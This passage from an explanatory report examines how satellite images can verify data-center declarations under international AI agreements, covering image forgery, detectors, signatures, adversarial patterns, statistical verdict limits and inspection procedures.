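Some alterations are less blatant. On February 28, an image of a burning ship at Iran's Konarak naval base appeared on X under the name of the Chinese company MizarVision. Werner (2026), in *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, reports that it closely resembled an image from Vantor's WorldView-1 satellite. The posted image was in color, but WorldView-1 records only in black and white. An AI program had apparently added the color, so a green field or a rusty roof in such a picture isn't evidence that the real field is green or the real roof rusty. Werner attributes the post to MizarVision, but DW quotes the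 company as saying that all accounts on X under its name are impostors, so it is unclear who posted the image.

#### A forgery tool inside Google Earth

On July 30, 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users choose a place and describe what they wanted to see there. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR journalists easily produced an image of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the nuclear analyst Matt Korda shows a fake Russian missile silo that he placed beside a real one. Google withdrew the feature a day after launching it.

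Google had said that every generated image carried a SynthID watermark, which its tools can detect. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved this, and that casual viewers wouldn't check anyway. A surviving watermark can identify an image as generated, but a missing one doesn't show that an image is genuine, because other programs don't add it.

The researcher Jake Godin told NPR that governments will now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. An inspected government could do the same with an image of an undeclared data center. An analyst using commercial images can respond by giving the image's catalog number, so that anyone can buy the same image from the satellite operator.

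#### What a forged stereo pair would require

The forgeries above were single pictures on social media, without sensor models. Deceiving an analyst who measures heights takes more work. To make a 12 m hall look 15 m tall in a pair with a base-to-height ratio of 0.5, the forger has to increase the roof's shift between the images by

$$3\ \text{m} \times 0.5 = 1.5\ \text{m},$$

or 5 pixels at 30 cm per pixel. With the sun 50 degrees above the horizon, the shadow in each image also has to grow by 2.5 m, or about 8 pixels, and cover the right objects.

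Removing a hall is harder still, because the forger has to erase it from every image anyone can obtain, including free Sentinel-2 images. If the analyst pairs an edited image with a genuine one from another operator, the software finds no proper match where the hall stands, and a forger who controls one government's archive can't prevent that.

### Software that detects forgeries

Programs that look for traces of image generators in the pixels perform very well on familiar material and much worse on anything new. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested five of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They built a collection of 18,410 real, generated and edited images from several sensors and eight recent image generators. After training the detectors on part of it, they measured the share of images each one classified correctly:

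| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New generators and new sources of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The last column is the most relevant to verification, because a forger can choose a new generator and an analyst may buy images from a new satellite. Co-SPY also wrongly classified 46% of real images from unfamiliar sources as fake, compared with 11% of those from familiar sources.

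Even the best detector in that column would raise mostly false alarms if forgeries were rare. DINOv3-sup recognized 72% of the fake images and wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones. Among 1,000 images, 10 of them forged, it would flag about 7 forgeries and 69 genuine images.

A large training set doesn't solve the problem if its images are too similar. The detectors that Arndt and colleagues trained on FSI, an older collection, scored 98 to 100% on FSI's own test images but only 45 to 64% on the new collection. Guessing would give 50%. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained its detectors on about 134,000 images from FSI and DM-AER, another collection that Arndt and colleagues criticize for its lack of variety. Its results may therefore be weak evidence of how well detectors catch forgeries made with newer tools.

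An analyst usually also wants to know which part of an image someone has changed. The usual score for this is F1, which combines the share of altered pixels that a program finds with the share of its flagged pixels that are actually altered. A perfect score is 1. The program TruFor scored 0.95 on the collection it was trained on and 0.27 on the new one. Training it on the new collection raised its score there to 0.80, but that test used kinds of edits it had seen in training.

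Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image were among the hardest edits to locate. This is a problem for verification because a forger could cover cooling units with a piece of plain roof from the same building. Research on locating edits in satellite images is also at an early stage. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with only 30 altered images and 30 authentic ones.

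For now, a detector can flag images for closer examination, but it can't prove whether an image is genuine. A second image of the same place from another operator is better evidence.

### Signed images

A satellite operator can sign its images so that later changes can be detected without looking for signs of forgery. The operator's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the image file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If even one pixel has changed, the hash will be different and the check will fail.

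C2PA (2025), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials, to images and other media. It defines provenance as the facts about a file's history. A missing record isn't evidence of forgery, because the standard is voluntary and a screenshot normally loses the record.

Signatures are harder to use for satellite images because companies process the images several times before selling them. Correcting for terrain or sharpening the colors changes every pixel, so the original signature no longer matches. Each step needs its own signed record of its input, processing and output. For height measurements, the signature also has to cover the sensor model, the file that determines where the image lies and how tall its buildings are. Otherwise, someone could falsify the measurements by editing that file without changing the signed image.

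A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the operator signed it. The operator may still have signed an edited image, for example under government pressure, and objects in the image may be painted decoys. Even without signatures, an analyst can buy a second copy of an image from the operator and subtract it from the copy they already have. Any edit made to the first copy after the operator sold it shows up as a difference.

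### Patterns that mislead software

A party can also try to fool the programs that read the files without altering the files themselves. Neural networks sometimes misclassify an image after a small, carefully chosen change. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of altering satellite images to mislead a classifier. The researchers digitally inserted patches into the images and optimized each patch to work in several images of the same place, since satellites photograph a place in different light and seasons. They treated the ground as flat and ignored shadows.

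*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a more practical target, the detector that some satellites use to discard cloudy images on board and save bandwidth. The team designed a pattern that would make the detector label a clear scene as cloudy, so that the satellite would never send the image down. They restricted the pattern to mixtures of 80 exterior paints they had measured, and tried to make it blend in with its surroundings in visible light.

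But they tested the pattern only by inserting it into existing images, and they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. Each cell would be 20 m wide on the ground, so a 10-by-10 pattern would measure 200 m on each side. At the time, they knew of only one study of aerial or satellite images that included a physical test, and it involved a car detector. No one seems to have published a test yet of such a pattern painted on the ground and photographed from a satellite.

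If the attack worked, it would be most harmful early in a search, because nobody orders a sharp image of a place that the first filter has removed. Repeated observation could expose it. Where each pass has a 30% chance of clear sky, the chance that 20 independent passes are all cloudy is

$$0.7^{20} = 0.08\% .$$

A spot that is always marked as cloudy while its surroundings are often clear is worth checking manually, but this pattern can only be found if the satellite keeps a record of the data it discards.

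More recently, Wang, Hui and colleagues (2024, *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*) added faint noise to both images of a stereo pair to make a neural network match the wrong pixels. The noise could also be designed with an ordinary image classifier, without access to the stereo network. In one test, the most common disparity in the results moved from about zero to about 180 pixels. The tests used street scenes and computer-generated images, so the size of the effect on satellite pairs is unknown. An attacker would also need access to the image files, and signatures or a fresh copy from the operator would protect against such tampering.

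Stereo matching can also fail on ordinary objects, without a neural network or any access to the files. Suppose identical units stand in rows 3 m apart on a roof, spaced along the direction between the two viewing positions. Software may match one row with its neighbor and misjudge the shift by 3 m. The resulting height error is

$$\frac{3\ \text{m}}{0.5} = 6\ \text{m} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{3\ \text{m}}{0.8} = 3.75\ \text{m},$$

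depending on whether the base-to-height ratio is 0.5 or 0.8. An owner could create the same effect deliberately with painted stripes. Since the roof has only one true height, the disagreement between pairs with different ratios reveals the false match.

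## Reaching a verdict and using it in an agreement

After measuring a site, an analyst compares the result with the owner's claim and reaches one of three findings: consistent, inconsistent or undecided. Without the undecided finding, the analyst would have to count a vague measurement for or against the owner, even though it supports neither conclusion.

### Setting limits before measuring

A simple rule counts the standard deviations between the measured value $m$ and the claimed value $c$. Height errors are differences in meters, while power errors are factors, so the formula for power uses logarithms:

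$$z_{\text{height}} = \frac{|m-c|}{\sigma}, \qquad z_{\text{power}} = \frac{|\ln(m/c)|}{\sigma_{\ln}} .$$

Take the declared hall that is 12 m tall and has 100 MW of IT power. If 90% of height measurements fall within 1.2 m of the truth, $\sigma = 1.2/1.645 = 0.73$ m. If 80% of power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4, $\sigma_{\ln} = \ln 1.4/1.28 = 0.26$. The analyst could then set these limits:

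| Finding | Measured height | Estimated IT power | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Within 1.2 m of the claim | 71 to 140 MW | Record the result and keep observing |
| Undecided | Off by 1.2 to 2.4 m | 42 to 71 MW, or 140 to 240 MW | Ask the owner, gather more evidence, perhaps inspect |
| Inconsistent | Off by more than 2.4 m | Below 42 MW or above 240 MW | Look for mistakes, then challenge the claim |

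The outer limits are about 3.3 standard deviations from the claim. If the errors are normal (lognormal for power), the estimate will fall outside these limits for about one in 1,000 honest declarations. That rate is unreliable for power, because it is extrapolated from an 80% range and doesn't account for mistakes such as the misidentified condensers at Fairwater. Even an estimate above 240 MW therefore needs support from another kind of evidence.

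A finding of "consistent" should also rule out the smallest violation that matters. Suppose a site declares 100 MW, and the smallest violation that matters is another 100 MW undeclared, for a total of 200 MW. An estimate of 140 MW, with an 80% range of 100 to 196 MW, just excludes that total. The estimate of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site doesn't rule out an extra 150 MW, so if that much matters, the finding there should be "undecided".

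The analyst has to fix the limits before measuring, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose the ones that give the preferred verdict. The analyst should also write down in advance which comparisons count. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ even if the claim is true. The meaning of the claim should be written down in advance too, such as whether the 100 MW includes cooling.

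An owner who knows the limits can try to stay just inside them. For verification in general, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting outsiders vet some details publicly while keeping others secret. Here, the limits could be public, but the owner wouldn't know what other evidence the analyst planned to use.

### Missed violations and false accusations

A higher limit spares honest owners but misses more violations. The table shows what happens if the analyst questions every site declared at 100 MW whose estimate exceeds a given limit:

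| Limit | Honest sites questioned | Missed if the true power is 150 MW | Missed at 200 MW | Missed at 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MW | 10% | 40% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 200 MW | 0.4% | 86% | 50% | 6% |
| 240 MW | 0.04% | 96% | 76% | 20% |

A limit of 140 MW makes sense for sending a letter but not for making an accusation. It would also trigger too many inspections, since it would flag about 30 of 300 honest sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) per country each year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year.

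The probability that a site is in violation also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 5% of the sites declared at 100 MW really have 200 MW and the rest are honest. An estimate of 200 MW is 33 times as likely at a 200 MW site as at an honest one, so it raises the odds of a violation from 1:19 to about 33:19, a probability of 63%. That is enough to justify questioning the owner, but more than a third of the owners questioned will be honest. An estimate of 130 MW lowers the probability from 5% to 2%.

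More evidence should change the odds only if it has a separate origin. Suppose a trade journal reports that the hall has 200 MW, and such a report is three times as likely if the figure is true as if it is false. The probability of a violation rises from 63% to 84%. If five websites copy the report and the analyst counts each copy as new evidence, the odds grow by another factor of $3^5 = 243$, although the copies add no information.

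Some copies are harder to recognize. An owner's permit application and press release may repeat the same planning figure, and two analysts who count fans in the same blurred image may make the same mistake. A useful test is whether a single error could have produced both pieces of evidence.

### A full verdict on the declared hall

Before buying images, the analyst adopts the limits above and defines height as the distance from the surrounding pavement up to the main roof, and power as IT power. The violations that matter are an extra 5 m floor and an extra 100 MW.

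The images show a hall at the declared coordinates, with a roof 12.6 m above the pavement, give or take 1.2 m. That is 0.8 standard deviations from the declared height of 12 m, and about 40% of measurements of a 12 m hall would be off by at least that much. Another floor would make the hall 17 m tall, six standard deviations above the measured height. The declared height is therefore consistent with the images, although only pictures from the construction period can rule out a basement.

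The visible cooling units have a total capacity of 143 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 130 MW of IT power, with an 80% range of 93 to 182 MW. This estimate is one standard deviation from the claim, and about a third of estimates for honest sites would be at least that far off. The range excludes 200 MW. The verdict is that the images don't contradict the claim. It doesn't cover the type of chips or what they are used for.

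Now suppose the cooling units have a capacity of 220 MW instead. The estimate is then 200 MW, with a range of 143 to 280 MW. The declared 100 MW lies outside this range, 2.6 standard deviations away, so the finding is "undecided". The owner may be hiding capacity, but there are innocent explanations too:

- Some of the cooling units are spares. At Google's Omaha site, the visible towers suggested 2.4 times the published IT power.
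- The owner has installed cooling for a later expansion.
- The analyst has misidentified the equipment.

The size of the building can help choose between the explanations. If the hall measures 200 by 60 m and has two floors, 200 MW would require 8.3 kW per square meter of floor, more than at any of the sites compared earlier. This favors an innocent explanation, but denser racks could make 200 MW possible. The estimate justifies questions and perhaps an inspection, but it doesn't prove a breach.

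### From questions to an inspection

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Applied to the 200 MW estimate, they could look like this:

| Response | At this hall |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The owner supplies the cooling specifications and identifies any spare units |
| Focused investigation | The agency orders new images, asks another analyst to count the units and checks power data |
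| More intrusive verification | Inspectors enter the hall, count the racks and read the power meters |
| Precautionary pause | In an extreme case, the owner switches the computers off during the investigation |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose a limited sanction although some doubt remains |

Partial penalties are meant to deter a party from splitting a serious violation into several ambiguous ones. Suppose a country declares ten sites at 100 MW each, and the estimate for every one is 130 MW. Each site passes on its own, but if the errors are independent, the average excess is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 cases. But if all ten sites use the same type of cooling tower, a single error in the model could explain the whole pattern, so the analyst would need to calibrate the model at one of them before drawing a conclusion.

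*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a more formal path to an inspection. A country requests a challenge inspection, and an Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. The host and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors.

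The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the proposal models its inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

### What the report must record

Another analyst should be able to repeat the measurement without asking the author for help. The report therefore needs to include:

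- the operator, catalog number, time, GSD, viewing angle and sun angle of each image, with a hash of the image and its sensor model
- the coordinates, coordinate system, source and residual of every reference point and check point
- the outlines used for the roof and the ground, the software settings, and a map of cells that the software filled in
- the type and number of cooling units, their assumed capacity and the overhead
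- the limits, and the date on which the analyst fixed them
- the origin of each document
- the rejected explanations, with the evidence against each
- the parts of the declaration that the analyst did not test.

Small changes in assumptions can matter. If the overhead is 1.2 instead of 1.1, the cooling capacity of 143 MW gives an IT power of 119 MW instead of 130 MW. Entries for rejected explanations need to be equally specific. A reader can check "The units are not air-cooled condensers, because vapor plumes appear in two winter images", but not an entry that says only "Equipment confirmed".

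Recognizing equipment takes training, so two analysts should count the cooling units separately and then compare results. If they agree, the count is probably right, but they could both have used an old or altered image.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency uses images

The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Governments also give the agency their own images, as they did with Iran's undeclared enrichment work.

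Satellite images are only a small part of the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that the agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Its inspectors also visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Under a similar rule for data centers, inspectors would enter a hall before the roof is closed, while satellites can still see the foundations.

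Inspectors can't enter a building just because an image looks suspicious. The agency first compares the image with the government's declaration and asks about any differences. In countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 extension of the inspection rules, inspectors can then request access to look for undeclared material, usually with 24 hours' notice. If that isn't enough, the agency can demand a special inspection.

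In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites at Yongbyon in North Korea. Its own measurements had suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and US satellite images showed the two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The images helped to justify the request but couldn't replace samples from the waste. The refusal still gave the agency's board grounds to report the country to the UN Security Council.

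### The role of images in proposals for AI agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found satellite surveillance in six, more than any other method of detecting hidden computing capacity. Their comparison shows which methods each proposal includes, not whether those methods still work when an agreement covers smaller amounts of computing. Four works show how much the expectations differ:

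| Proposal | What images should do | What other methods should do |
|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Find undeclared data centers and chip factories by their appearance and heat | Inspectors check chips, activity logs and total computing capacity; energy, customs and financial data help find hidden sites |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Detect the construction of data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure | A registry tracks chips from the factory onward; inspectors count them at declared sites |
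| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Help identify suspect sites for inspection | Chip security features, network taps, sensors and people with inside knowledge provide the main assurance |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Check declared sites independently and reveal large discrepancies | Mandatory reports, sales records and inspections locate the chips; power data point to further suspects |

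*Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives the most hopeful assessment of infrared images, because heat from computers is hard to mask. But it mentions that an owner could pump the heat into a large body of water. Even without this, a thermal camera may detect less than 1% of the heat, as the earlier calculation for a 100 MW site showed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking AI chips, with a possible exception for rules that only concern sites with more than 50,000 of them. By its figures, such a site would need about 60 MW.

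*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts images among 15 supplementary methods, which are either too limited or too easy to evade. They can still be useful because trying to evade them can expose the owner in other ways. For example, an owner who builds a data center underwater to hide it may have to hire one of the few companies with experience in such work, and an employee could report the project.

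The fourth proposal is the clearest about what size of cluster images can help to check. It rates satellite and aerial images as very useful for checking other countries' clusters of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but doesn't list them as useful for 100 or fewer. Its rules, however, would cover any cluster above 16. Satellites would help most on the first day, when inspectors would bring clusters above 10,000 under monitoring. Smaller clusters would follow over two years, mainly through sales records, interviews and inspections. Since a few large sites hold most AI chips, images could still help to check most of the world's capacity.

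These ratings are judgments, not measured detection rates. The four works are also not independent. Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett are each an author of two, and one work thanks the lead author of another for suggestions. Their agreement that images need support from inspections is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent works would be.

The proposals differ mainly on how small a site can be and still matter. Images could be a main source of evidence for a rule about 100 MW sites, but they would be nearly irrelevant for a rule about 16 chips.

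Power data have a similar limit. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible from space, but so does an aluminum smelter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters to check that none has become a secret data center. That is practical because there are relatively few smelters, but it wouldn't work for sites that draw 6 MW, because there are too many of them.

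### Objections to relying on satellite images

Governments may refuse to share their best images because these would reveal what their satellites can do. The proposal for an agreement on superintelligence doesn't require them to share these images. It would create an office that receives intelligence in confidence, much as the IAEA does. A government can also tell inspectors where to look and let them buy a commercial image of the place. Commercial images work well for construction and large equipment, but if only a secret satellite can see the evidence, other countries still have to trust the government that supplied it.

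Commercial images come from a few companies, and the restrictions of 2026 showed how quickly access can end. Contracts with operators in several countries would reduce the risk, as would a shared archive that members fill before any dispute. Members of the proposed agreement promise not to interfere with each other's means of verification, including satellites, but the text doesn't clearly stop a government from telling its own companies to withhold images. A separate promise to keep commercial images available would fix this.

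Measurements can also expose secrets. A detailed report on a data center's cooling and power supply could help a competitor or someone planning an attack. A precise model with every substation labeled is more useful to them than the raw images, which anyone can already buy. The agency could publish only the finding and the images' catalog numbers, and give the full report to a second analyst who is bound to secrecy.

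*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some data centers run classified government networks, so their owners may refuse inspections. It therefore recommends not putting AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities. Where that has already happened, satellites can still check the size of the building and its cooling, but an undecided finding may stay undecided without an inspection.

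### Adoption by late 2026

No government or international body appears to have adopted satellite monitoring of data centers under an AI agreement by late 2026, though the evidence for this is indirect. The Federation of American Scientists was still recommending in 2026 that international organizations consider it, and in July of that year Koopmanschap and Barten were comparing proposals rather than working systems. Intelligence agencies may already be watching foreign data centers secretly.

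*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist yet, but suggests that governments could already fund trials of verification with satellite data. A trial could start at sites whose owners agree to disclose their true capacity after the analysts submit their verdicts. It would show how often sites with honest owners are judged "undecided", which nobody has measured yet.
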